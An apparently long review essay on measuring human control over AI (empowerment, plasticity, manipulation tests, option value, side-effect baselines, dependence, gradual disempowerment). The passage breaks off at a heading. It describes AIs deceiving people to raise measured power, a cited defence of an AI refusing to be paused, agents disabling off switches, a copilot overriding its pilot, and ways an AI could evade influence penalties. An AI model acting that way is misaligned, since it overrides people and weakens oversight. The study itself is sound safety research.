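Abel and colleagues define empowerment as a maximum over a set of available policies, which need not include every conceivable behaviour. Shrinking this set can lower the score but never raise it. Turner's measure of corrigibility similarly counts only policies that are cognitively accessible to the human. If persuaded users can no longer bring themselves to request anything but outcome 1, their set contains a single policy and their empowerment is zero.

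The result then depends on which policies belong in the set. Suppose the channel starts before the conversation, so that the input is what the user plans to request. If the assistant always persuades users to request outcome 1, all four plans lead to the same request and empowerment is again zero. But if the set also includes plans such as "request outcome 3 whatever the assistant says", and users can stick to them, empowerment is 2 bits. If users who plan to request outcomes 2, 3 or 4 stick to their plans a quarter of the time, it is about 0.40 bits.

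In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, Turner stipulates which of the AI's actions override the human's choices. One commenter warned that anything the designer forgets to define as manipulation is "fully up for grabs". Another imagined a human locked in a box with a computer that gives complete control over the AI, but only to someone who enters the right password. Typing that password is a possible human policy, so the human's influence is formally enormous. This influence clearly should not count, but it is hard to write a general rule that excludes it.

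Suppose a measure gave less weight to policies that take the human more effort to adopt. Manipulation would then show up as a change in that effort, but so would honest advice. For example, someone who has just learned that a bridge is unsafe will find it much harder to bring themselves to drive across it.

### Plasticity as the mirror of empowerment

Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its actions, in bits:

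P = max I(O from step a to step b → A from step c to step d), where the maximum runs over a chosen set of environments.

O stands for the agent's observations, A for its actions, and the arrow for directed information. Ordinary directed information needs two sequences of equal length that both start at the beginning. Abel and colleagues extended it to any two stretches of time, and their version conditions on earlier events to remove common causes. One could use it to measure how much an AI's messages in January influenced a person's purchases in March. If the set contains only the agent's actual environment, there is nothing to maximise over.

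"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" proves that one party's plasticity equals the other's empowerment. It defines an agent as a rule that turns the history so far into an action, and an environment as a rule that turns it into an observation. Swapping actions and observations turns either one into the other, so plasticity and empowerment are the same quantity seen from opposite sides. "Empowerment" here means influence under the behaviour that actually occurs, like effective empowerment, rather than a capacity.

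One example is a poker game between Alice and Bob, in which each player's actions are the other's observations. So Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment, and vice versa. A player with more chips can make a wider range of bets, which gives that player more potential influence and makes the opponent potentially more plastic.

Abel and colleagues also proved that the two directions share a limited budget. For an exchange of n steps, it comes to

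empowerment + plasticity ≤ n log₂ k,

where k is the number of different signals available to whichever side has fewer. They illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever fully controls the light. At the other end the lever does nothing and a coin toss sets the light, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. The rooms between them mix the two.

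Their paper is about agents in general, but its results apply to a person and an AI. Each one's plasticity is the other's influence over it. In the earlier example, a user follows an assistant's random suggestions for ten rounds. With four possible requests per round, the budget is 20 bits. The suggestions account for 18 of them, leaving the user with 2. A user who ignored the suggestions and chose freely could have had all 20.

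This trade-off is much weaker outside small examples. If a person can send any of a million messages and the AI's replies are at least as varied, the limit is about 20 bits per message, so both sides can have plenty of influence. The limit applies only when we measure influence in both directions over the same period. Abel and colleagues note that an agent may alternate between phases of high plasticity and high empowerment, as a manager might read reports in the morning and give orders in the afternoon.

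A person's plasticity should not be as low as possible either. The owner who corrects a trading agent after reading its daily report has to let the report influence her. If she responds differently to each of four equally likely reports, 2 bits a day pass from the AI to her actions. If zero bits passed, she would be ignoring the reports and could not keep the agent on target.

### Influence is not the same as manipulation

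Plasticity does not distinguish information that helps people from pressure that overrides them. In the table, the bus routes and the randomly chosen shops are equally likely and independent from day to day.

| What the assistant does each day | What the user does | Influence on the user (bits a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfully reports which one of four bus routes is running | Takes that route | 2 |
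| Picks one of four shops at random and frightens the user into buying there | Buys there | 2 |
| Frightens the user into buying from shop 1 | Buys there | 0 |

The last assistant scores zero because neither its messages nor the user's purchases ever vary. Abel and colleagues show more generally that an agent has zero plasticity in every deterministic environment, because an environment that could not have been otherwise gives the agent nothing to react to. So if a developer used this measure to penalise an AI for influencing people, the AI could avoid the penalty by pushing everyone towards the same choice every time.

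The measure also rises when an agent responds to noise. Lucas and Precup trained a simulated agent to maximise its own plasticity and let it choose between a room where it could move freely and one where every action took it to a random cell. It headed for the random room. A person who reacts to every random notification would likewise be highly plastic, whether or not anyone is manipulating them.

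One could instead maximise over a set of environments that includes an assistant arguing for a different outcome each day, but this would measure how persuadable the person is. A gullible user would score 2 bits even if their own assistant never tried to persuade them.

A randomised trial can detect the persuader that plasticity missed. Suppose half the users get the persuading assistant and always request outcome 1, while the other half get the obeying assistant and their requests are spread evenly over all four outcomes. Knowing which assistant a user had then removes 0.55 bits of uncertainty about their request. The trial would give the same result for an assistant that truthfully warned people that outcomes 2, 3 and 4 were dangerous.

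Abel and colleagues mention that one could measure influence on an agent's policy or internal state instead of its actions. In people, this might reveal a change in beliefs before it affected behaviour. But it would not distinguish true beliefs from false ones, and beliefs are much harder to observe than actions.

### Does the person's goal still affect their choice?

Turner suggests a different way to recognise manipulation, which is to check whether people's goals still affect what they choose. After honest persuasion, people who like red shoes buy red shoes and people who like blue shoes buy blue ones. If people buy red shoes regardless of their goals, Turner considers that manipulation.

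We can express this as the mutual information between the person's goal and their choice, given what the AI said. If equal numbers of people want each of the two colours, it is 1 bit after honest persuasion and zero if everyone ends up buying red. This measure closely resembles goal revelation, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note is zero when behaviour does not depend on the goal, but it leaves out what happens after the person's choice.

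A test for manipulation must take the AI's message into account. Suppose a traveller wants to go north or south, and on random days the station swaps the two platforms. An honest assistant tells the traveller which platform is which. An observer who sees only the traveller's choice of platform learns nothing about where they want to go, so a test that left out the message would count the assistant as a manipulator. If the observer also knows the message, they can infer the destination with certainty.

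Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give a formula that helps to locate where the link between goals and outcomes breaks:

H(G | ξ) = H(G | Z) + H(Z | ξ).

G is the goal, ξ the course of events, and Z the behaviour the goal leads to. The left side is the uncertainty about the goal that remains after watching events. The first term on the right, called aliasing, arises when people with different goals behave identically. The second, called ambiguity, arises when different behaviour has indistinguishable results. With the ignoring assistant, both bits of lost information are ambiguity, because people make different requests and get the same outcome. With the persuading assistant, both bits are aliasing. The formula therefore distinguishes two assistants that have the same goal revelation, effective empowerment and transfer entropy.

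Aliasing can also occur without manipulation. When a fire alarm goes off, people leave the building whether they came to work, eat or see a friend. Their goals don't affect what they do, but a true alarm does not manipulate them. The bus report in the table is a similar case, because the user takes the only route that is running, whatever their destination.

A false fire alarm would produce the same goals, message and behaviour as a true one, so no calculation from these three alone can distinguish them. To do so, Turner adds the condition that manipulation reduces how well people could achieve a wide range of goals, while persuasion does not. A true alarm lets people escape and pursue their goals another day, whereas a false one only interrupts them. But applying this condition requires knowing whether there was a fire, and more generally what would have happened if the AI had said something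 else.

Checking whether the AI's messages carry information about the world is not enough to detect manipulation. If a laboratory has a gas leak one day in four, an alarm that sounds on exactly those days carries 0.81 bits a day about leaks, and an alarm that sounds at random carries none. But an alarm that sounds on exactly the days without a leak also carries 0.81 bits a day, because swapping the labels does not change mutual information.

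Requiring every message to be true would exclude that alarm, but people can also manipulate with the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tells another person about real, recent plane crashes to stop them from boarding a plane.

### When the AI changes the goal

The goal–choice test can also fail when an AI changes what people want. Suppose an assistant persuades people with goal 1 to adopt goal 2, people with goal 2 to adopt goal 3, and so on, with people who had goal 4 adopting goal 1. Everyone then requests and receives what they now want. The mutual information between goal and choice is 2 bits whether we use the old goals or the new ones, so the test doesn't detect that the assistant has changed everyone's goal.

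Individual power can also miss manipulation. It measures what a person would attain if they had each goal on the list, so an assistant that made everyone want outcome 1 could still give them the full 2 bits if it would have served the other goals too. Comparing outcomes with the original goals would reveal the change, but it would also count every sincere change of mind as a loss. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that the goal is fixed before the interaction begins and that its probabilities don't depend on the AI's policy.

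This assumption leaves out the goal-setting half of control. Chin and colleagues list replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as one way to lose control.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares how a person's goals change when an AI acts with how they would change naturally, under a baseline AI that does nothing. It represents the person's goals as a reward function, which scores outcomes. The reward function is "uninfluenceable" if no possible AI policy alters how it would naturally change. An AI has an incentive to push a person towards a particular reward function if that function is the most likely final one under some optimal policy but not under the baseline.

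The paper calls this last definition rough, and it misses some clear cases of manipulation. If 40% of people would have come to want outcome 1 anyway, and no other goal was more common, an AI that raised the share to 100% would not count as manipulative under this definition. Comparing the whole distribution of goals with the baseline would detect that change.

Choosing a baseline is harder. Carroll and colleagues note that the absence of a recommender system could mean random recommendations, posts in date order, a competitor's system, or no platform at all. Each baseline could give a different answer. They also point out that natural change isn't necessarily good, since people might become more polarised without the system. Some influence on goals is also welcome; for example, a student may ask a recommender system to get them more interested in mathematics.

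### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Definitions of manipulation outside information theory mostly involve factors that the probabilities of messages and choices do not capture. Carroll and colleagues organise these definitions around incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find problems with each.

An AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. To look for such incentives, one can draw a diagram of causes and effects and check whether any path runs from the AI's actions to its reward through a person's beliefs or behaviour. This helps in designing safer systems, but an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An AI may never learn to exploit an incentive, and an untrained AI could manipulate someone by chance, though this is very unlikely.

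Requiring intent is meant to exclude such accidents. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition by Ward and colleagues that depends only on behaviour, under which an AI intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some alternative policy just as good for it. A developer could test a copy of the persuading assistant by guaranteeing that the user will request outcome 1. If the copy stops arguing, it was probably arguing to get that request. But a doctor who explains why a patient needs an operation would also stop once the patient had agreed, so showing that influence is deliberate does not show that it is manipulation rather than persuasion.

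Intent is also difficult to attribute when an AI acts independently of its designers. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring it from the aims of the designers, the product or the user, or from foreseeable effects. Foreseeable effects seem the most practical basis for gradual harms. In the paper's example, a platform keeps people online when they want to leave. Each time, they may only leave a load of laundry undone, but they may eventually lose years to mindless scrolling.

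Covertness is closer to what matters for control. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an attempt to influence them is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't, so manipulation requires that the person is to some degree unaware of what is happening. It isn't obvious what they have to be unaware of, since few people understand how any AI system was trained or chooses its answers. Asking people whether they noticed an attempt to influence them is unreliable, because the question can prompt them to say they did.

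*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives guilt trips as a counterexample to the idea that manipulation must be covert, since they can work even when the target knows what the other person is doing, as is often the case. More recent definitions focus on how the influence works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly describes it as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgments, and says it is often but not always covert.

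These definitions can cover guilt trips, as well as true stories about plane crashes if the speaker exploits a bias. Some cases remain hard, such as Carroll and colleagues' example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which give most people no new information but do not clearly seem manipulative.

Harm is probably the least suitable criterion for a measure of control. Carroll and colleagues note that some manipulation might be beneficial, such as changing the default on a form so that more people become organ donors. If an AI tricked someone into a healthier diet, that person might be better off but would not be in control of what they ate.

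Researchers can measure assent by asking people in advance how they want to be influenced. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, then asking later whether they approve of any change. The first answer is more useful because an AI that has changed what someone wants may also have changed what they approve of.

### An AI that increases power by deceiving people

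A measure of human power can reward manipulation. Heitzig and Potham concluded in 2025 that an AI maximising their measure might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if accurate beliefs would make those people's goals harder to attain. The problem arises when people who understand each other's incentives end up in a situation that is bad for all of them.

Suppose two neighbours each have four possible goals. Each can attain any of these goals with 90% probability if they lend each other tools, and with 50% probability if neither lends. Each would rather borrow without lending and correctly expects the other not to retaliate, so neither lends. An AI could falsely tell each of them that the other will stop lending to anyone who doesn't lend in return. Both would then lend, and with an exponent of 2 and no discounting, each neighbour's individual power would rise from zero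 to 1.70 bits.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) hypothesise this behaviour but do not analyse it formally. They defend it, as they defend an AI's refusal to be paused, by pointing to the overall gain in human power. That defence is weak if control includes setting one's own goals and plans. The neighbours can attain more, but the AI has in effect decided for them that they will cooperate. They might also stop trusting what it tells them once they find out.

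Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for differences between what people believe about each other and how the AI's model predicts they will behave. The penalty would have to be large enough to deter lying. Suppose each neighbour thinks there is a 90% chance that the other would retaliate, and the true chance is 10%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of such differences, is then 0.53 bits. An AI that subtracted this from each neighbour's power would still lie, unless the penalty had more than about three times the weight of power.

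The penalty also misses lies that come true. If a project succeeds only when both neighbours join, an AI could falsely tell each that the other has already decided to join. Both would then join, so each would have been right about what the other would do.

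## Can these measures detect a slow loss of options?

An AI can also take away options without refusing a request or misleading anyone. Empowerment detects this when it happens in one step, as with the narrowing assistant, which scores 1 bit instead of 2. It is much less reliable when the options disappear over months, when trivial options replace a few important ones, or when people lose only what they could do without the AI. Economists have studied the value of keeping options open since the 1970s, and their work shows what a count in bits leaves out.

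### What an option is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (1974), developed the idea of option value for irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. The OECD, which calls it quasi-option value, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying such a decision. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out in a model with two periods. Land developed in the first period stays developed. If the owner waits, they learn what each use of the land is worth before choosing again:

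option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]).

E is the average over what the owner might learn. The first term is the value of choosing after learning, and the second is the value of choosing now, based on averages. The difference is never negative, because an owner who waits can still make the choice they would have made now.

Suppose an AI agent proposes to permanently delete a company's old records. Keeping them next year would cost £2,000, and there is a 10% chance of a lawsuit that would make them worth £11,000. Keeping them would lose £900 on average, so an agent that decides on averages would delete them now. But if the company will know whether there is a lawsuit before it has to pay the £2,000, it can wait and keep the records only if it needs them. Waiting gives it a 10% chance of a £9,000 net gain, worth £900 on average, so it should wait if holding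 the records until then costs less than £900.

The choice between keeping and deleting counts as 1 bit, whatever the sums of money are. It still counts as 1 bit if the company will learn nothing by waiting, although the option value is then zero. Fisher points out that waiting has value only because the decision maker learns something, and that the information has value only because they can still act on it.

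In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considered people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. He assumed that a menu is at least as good as any part of it. Someone who knew what they would want could judge each menu by its best item, so two menus combined would be no better than the better of the two. Kreps allowed the combined menu to be strictly better, and showed that people with such preferences choose as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes.

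Individual power with an exponent of 1 is similar. Inside the logarithm, it adds up a person's chances of attaining each goal, as if all the goals were equally likely future tastes and equally worth attaining. Kreps's theory doesn't require this, so an extra item can be worth a lot or nothing.

### A loss beyond the horizon

In another invented example, a designer rents four studios and can work in any of them. In January, her AI assistant ends one of the leases by giving five months' notice, which she can't withdraw. With a three-month horizon, her empowerment over where she works is 2 bits before and after the notice. With a five-month horizon, it falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The three-month measure first falls in March, two months too late to stop the assistant.

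A measure can't detect a loss that lies beyond its horizon. For detection to be useful, the horizon has to be longer than the time it takes to prevent or repair the loss, which might be days for a cancelled booking and years for a lost profession. Discounting the future has a similar effect to shortening the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a loss a year away counts for less than 3% of the same loss today.

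### Small steps on a logarithmic scale

Suppose an assistant lets its user order from 16 shops and drops one each month. The first loss lowers the user's score by log₂(16/15) ≈ 0.09 bits, while the drop from two shops to one lowers it by a whole bit. After eight months, half the shops are gone, but the score has fallen only from 4 bits to 3.

An alarm that went off whenever the user lost at least half a bit in a month would stay silent for 13 months and sound when only two shops were left. If it instead measured the loss from the original 4 bits, it would sound in the fifth month.

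The logarithm is defensible, since losing one's last alternative usually matters more than losing one of many. Heitzig and Potham weight such losses even more heavily when they combine the power of several people. In simpler notation, each person adds 2^(−cI) to a total that the AI tries to keep low, where I is the person's power and c determines how strongly the AI protects people who have little of it. With c at 1, going from two attainable goals to one counts 120 times as much as going from 16 to 15, compared with 11 times in bits. With c at 2, reducing one person from 1 bit to zero outweighs raising three others from 1 bit to any level. This weighting protects people with almost no power left, but it makes the early part of a gradual loss look even smaller.

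### Which options disappear

Because empowerment and individual power count vital and trivial options equally, trivial gains can hide an important loss. Suppose a phone assistant with 16 functions removes emergency calls and adds two ringtones. The user's empowerment rises by 0.09 bits, and so does their individual power if each function is a goal. But if the user has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of needing an emergency call that would be worth £2 million to them, the function they lost was worth £2,000 a year on average.

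Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) make a related objection to penalising an AI for reducing empowerment in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. If the AI destroyed a dish of sushi and put a vase in its place, empowerment could stay the same. They suggest weighting some states more heavily than others and learning the weights from human feedback. That would help with the emergency calls, but again only if the AI knew what people value.

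A simpler improvement is to list the options a person has lost, without letting new ones offset them. The list would at least show that emergency calls had disappeared, although it would give that loss no more weight than the loss of a ringtone.

### Choosing a baseline

Measuring a loss requires a baseline to compare the present with. Suppose a user has 10 of the original 16 shops left after six months. Two closed, and the assistant dropped four, including one in the last month. A competitor's assistant would have dropped only one of those four.

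| Baseline | Shops available under the baseline | Loss (bits) | Loss as a share of all 16 shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 16 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Inaction (the assistant never drops a shop) | 14 | 0.49 | 25% |
| Reference policy (the competitor's assistant) | 13 | 0.38 | 19% |
| Stepwise inaction (the assistant drops no shop in the last month) | 11 | 0.14 | 6% |

A starting-state baseline counts shops that closed on their own as losses caused by the assistant. An inaction baseline isolates the assistant's own effect, but the longer an AI has been in use, the harder it is to know what would have happened without it. A stepwise inaction baseline is easier to estimate, but each month's loss becomes part of the next month's baseline, so a slow loss shows up only when the monthly losses are added together. With a reference policy as the baseline, the result depends on the policy chosen,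 so the measured loss would be zero if the competitor's assistant dropped the same four shops.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies people affected by someone else's assistant. It measures their effective empowerment against a reference policy, such as acting at random, and adds up the difference over a whole episode, so repeated small losses accumulate. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal that the reference should be an agent that always delegates to the human. This seems a better reference for human control than random behaviour, because it compares what people can do now with what they could have done if the AI had left every decision to them.

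### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Researchers first used several of these baselines to stop AI agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward. Their main measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to all N possible states:

d(s; b) = (1/N) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over the states y.

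Here s is the current state, b is the baseline state, and R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula ignores gains, so it penalizes replacing the sushi with a vase.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating it was irreversible. With inaction as the baseline, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt saved it, collected the reward and put it back to be destroyed, as would have happened without the agent. Stepwise inaction avoided both problems, but they note that it can also fail. If an AI is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the AI isn't penalized for spilling it.

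Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the measure to attainable utility preservation. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the penalty for an action a is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|, summed over the auxiliary rewards i.

Qᵢ is how much of reward i the agent could collect from then on. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because the designers want to discourage the agent from gaining the ability to collect rewards by avoiding being switched off. As few as five randomly generated reward functions made the agent avoid side effects, which suggests that keeping many goals attainable tends to protect the one that matters.

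Comparing only one step at a time can hide a delayed loss. In one test, the agent would be shut down unless it disabled its off switch within two steps. The penalty for disabling it in the first step was 1 instead of 250, because an agent that did nothing in the first step could still disable the switch in the second. The simplest version of the method failed this test. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing simulated futures several steps long, which again requires choosing a horizon.

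A more basic limitation of both methods as measures of human control, which Heitzig and Potham point out, is that they track what becomes impossible for the AI, not for people. If a household robot changed the locks and kept the only key, it could still enter every room, so relative reachability would register no loss. Yang and colleagues similarly object that a state can remain reachable while somebody else decides whether anyone gets there.

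Later work has changed the methods but has not settled which baseline to use. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to do tasks it might be given later, but assumes somebody supplies the baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary rewards with scores from a group of overseers.

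Researchers have also recently studied whether an agent's individual actions can be undone. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces this question to research on side effects. *POLAR* (2026) scores an agent's actions from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse scores 1, one that people can only partly compensate for scores less, and one that irreversibly uses something up scores 0. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into reversibility classes. These checks are practical, but because they assess each action separately, they would miss the assistant that drops a shop every month. The user could restore any of the shops with a click, but won't if they never notice the loss.

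### Depending on the AI

A person can also lose abilities that they don't currently need. Suppose a shopkeeper can do any of 16 tasks with an AI's help and four without it. Two years later, out of practice, they can do only two alone. Their individual power stays at 4 bits with the AI but falls from 2 bits to 1 without it. This loss doesn't show up in measurements taken only while the AI is running, and it wouldn't show up in an ordinary log either if the AI were never off.

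The loss matters as soon as the AI breaks down, its developer raises the price, or the shopkeeper wants to switch it off. Switching it off now reduces the shopkeeper's power by 3 bits instead of 2, which also gives an AI that maximises human power less reason to allow it. The obvious solution is to measure people's power twice, once with the AI and once without it.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI itself take the second number into account. When it plans, it would assume that it might stop acting at any step, temporarily or permanently. They recommend a failure rate above 1 − γ, where γ is the AI's discount factor, so an AI with a factor of 0.99 would assume a risk of more than 1% per step.

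Suppose the AI could offer a new service that would raise the shopkeeper's power from 4 bits to 4.2, but reduce their power when acting alone from 2 bits to 1. An AI that maximised average power in bits would offer the service unless it thought the chance of failure was above one in six. Heitzig and Potham's objective gives more weight to situations in which people have little power. With the objective's main parameters set to 1, the AI would minimise the average of 2^(−I) and would withhold the service if it thought the chance of failure was above about 3%.

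They also suggest that the AI should plan for becoming corrupted, after which it would try to minimise human power. Suppose an AI holds the only administrator password for the shopkeeper's accounts. If it merely stopped working, the shopkeeper could recover the accounts through the bank, but a hostile AI could empty them first. Planning for hostility therefore gives the AI a much stronger reason to give up the password than planning for failure does. It might also give the AI a reason to leave its off switch working.

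These proposals are promising, but Heitzig and Potham give no simulations of them. The AI would need an accurate model of how people's skills fade, and a designer would have to choose the failure rates. If the rates were too low, the AI would still encourage dependence, and if they were too high, it would withhold help that people could safely use.

### Gradual disempowerment

Dependence can also develop across a whole society. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence by handing it to AI in many small steps, even if no AI seizes power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work and participation. As AI replaces both, that need weakens, and formal controls such as voting and consumer choice may weaken too. Losses in one area can then speed up losses in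 another. For example, people whose work is no longer needed may have less influence over politics.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on disenfranchisement, but measures of what one person can do are better suited to detecting incapacitation. People could have more choice than ever in their own lives while having no say in the direction of society.

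This gap can be large when people vote. Suppose 1,001 people decide a yes-or-no question by majority, and each expects the others to vote at random. Each person's vote then has a capacity of only about 0.0005 bits over the result. If an AI took over the decision, no individual would lose more than that, and the individual losses would add up to less than half a bit, but the voters as a group would lose a full bit. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could define a group's collective power by which shared goals its members could attain together. Such a measure would detect the loss.

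One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that delegating decisions does not disempower people who can take them back. This is more persuasive for a single obedient assistant than for competing companies. If 100 companies let AI make their decisions, any one that returned them to slower human managers might lose customers, even if all the companies would prefer to switch back together. Collective empowerment would remain high, because it is a maximum over everything the companies could do, including all acting at once. Collective power calculated from a realistic model of behaviour would be low if the companies were unlikely to coordinate.

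Another reply is that AI could make such coordination easier by warning people about the trend or helping them negotiate and enforce agreements. Whether small transfers add up to a loss of control therefore depends partly on whether people can still organise to reverse them, and a measure has to include an assumption about that.

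## What happens when an AI is built to maximise human empowerment?

A measure of human control can also serve as an AI's objective. Several groups have built assistants that try to increase people's empowerment, usually by using a proxy that is easier to estimate. In small tests, these assistants have helped people whose goals they did not know. Some have also stopped people from finishing a task, or taken options away from bystanders.

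### An alternative to Asimov's laws

In Isaac Asimov's stories, robots must never harm a human or let one come to harm. They must obey orders unless this would cause harm, and protect themselves unless this conflicts with the first two laws. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, argue that words like "harm" are too ambiguous for a robot to apply, and propose that it maximise three channel capacities instead.

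| Quantity | Channel runs from | Channel runs to | Replaces the law on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's actions | What the person senses | Avoiding harm |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's actions | What the robot senses | Obedience |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's actions | What the robot senses | Self-preservation |

In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but cannot hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximises it would move there without being told to, letting the person pass. It would do so only when the person is close enough to use the path within the time horizon over which empowerment is calculated.

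Transfer empowerment keeps the robot within the person's influence. It also rewards the robot for responding consistently, but Salge and Polani acknowledge that the response need not match what the person did. A robot that always turned left when told to turn right would score as well as an obedient one. They expect people to learn how the robot responds and use that knowledge to command it.

The three quantities also need weights. If human empowerment always came first, the robot would ignore the other two, because a small gain in human empowerment is nearly always available. Salge and Polani describe a computer game in which a companion character maximised a weighted sum. When enemies threatened both the companion and the player, the companion saved itself first, letting the player take minor damage, and then removed the threat to the player. This broke the order of Asimov's laws, but it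 left the player with a useful companion.

Salge and Polani conjecture that maximising human empowerment alone, over a long enough horizon, would produce the other two behaviours, since a destroyed robot cannot help anyone. If so, an AI could learn to protect itself even if its designers gave it no such goal. This would be useful in a dungeon game, but it would also give the AI a reason to resist being switched off.

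### Blocks and a lunar lander

*AvE* tested the idea with real people. Its assistants receive their ordinary reward plus a bonus for human empowerment, and the designer chooses the bonus's weight.

The first test used a simulated person on a grid, boxed in by blocks that only the assistant could move. The assistant did not know where the person wanted to go. With the person trapped in the centre, the assistant got them to their goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. Another assistant, which inferred the goal from the person's movements, was faster, at 2.6 steps, and always succeeded if it had only two candidate goals and one was correct. Its success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was correct, and to 50% when it considered every cell a possible goal. It sometimes put a block on top of the real goal, and the person then stood still beside the block, which gave the assistant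 no further clues.

On the grid, the researchers estimated empowerment by counting the distinct arrangements produced by 1,000 random sequences of moves. Their second test was a lunar lander game, where positions are continuous, so such a count is not very informative. They instead used the variance of the final positions in ten random simulated flights.

Variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. Two reachable spots 10 metres apart have a variance of 25, while ten spots in a row, 1 metre apart, have a variance of 8.25. But empowerment is higher for the ten spots, at 3.3 bits, than for the two, at 1 bit. Wind gusts that the pilot can't control also raise the variance, and the proxy relies on an assumption, stated in the paper, that the noise is the same everywhere.

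Twenty people played the game 50 times with each of two automatic copilots. Both copilots earned a reward for landing at the target, which they could not see, and one also earned the variance bonus. The bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33% (p < 0.0001). Participants reported that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also rated their own control higher with it, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

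The copilot helped mainly by slowing and steadying the craft. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, however, the copilot overrode the pilot, who wanted to land, and hovered instead. Hovering makes sense as a way to maximise the bonus, since a craft in the air can still reach many positions and one that has landed cannot.

### From grids to a kitchen

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* optimised effective empowerment, using neural networks to estimate it. The networks learn to score how likely a future state is, with and without information about the person's current action. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two scores, so it is higher when the person's actions have more effect on what happens later.

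With two blocks on the grid, this method did about as well as *AvE*'s. With more blocks, it did better, while *AvE*'s method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers also tested the method in the cooking game Overcooked, where the assistant helped a program trained to imitate human players prepare dishes. The table gives average scores.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | *AvE*'s method | Random assistant |
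|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In tests without real people, the new method did better than the other three assistants in every kitchen. Those three were weak, though, since the random assistant was the best or nearly the best of them each time. The new method beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%.

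The paper also proves that, with a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the average reward people achieve. This is consistent with the proof by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues that a measure unaffected by relabelling cannot guarantee success, because the lower bound relies on two extra assumptions. The first is that what people want is spread evenly over all possible states, which excludes the board of useless switches. The second is that the better an action is, given how the assistant actually behaves, the more often people choose it, which excludes users confused by a scrambled interface.

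*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a new task when there are finitely many states and no kind of reward is favoured in advance. Without those conditions, a state can have unlimited empowerment and give almost no help in adapting. For example, a thermostat with a million distinguishable settings between 20.000 and 20.001 °C would give its owner about 20 bits of empowerment, but no way to warm a cold room.

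Ji and colleagues also show how the choice of quantity changes behaviour. An agent that maximises empowerment climbs to a mountain peak and stays there because every trail is open from the top, whereas one that maximises effective empowerment takes the trails down. To their knowledge, nobody had maximised empowerment itself at scale in complex continuous settings, so the large experiments concern agents that maximise effective empowerment.

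### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

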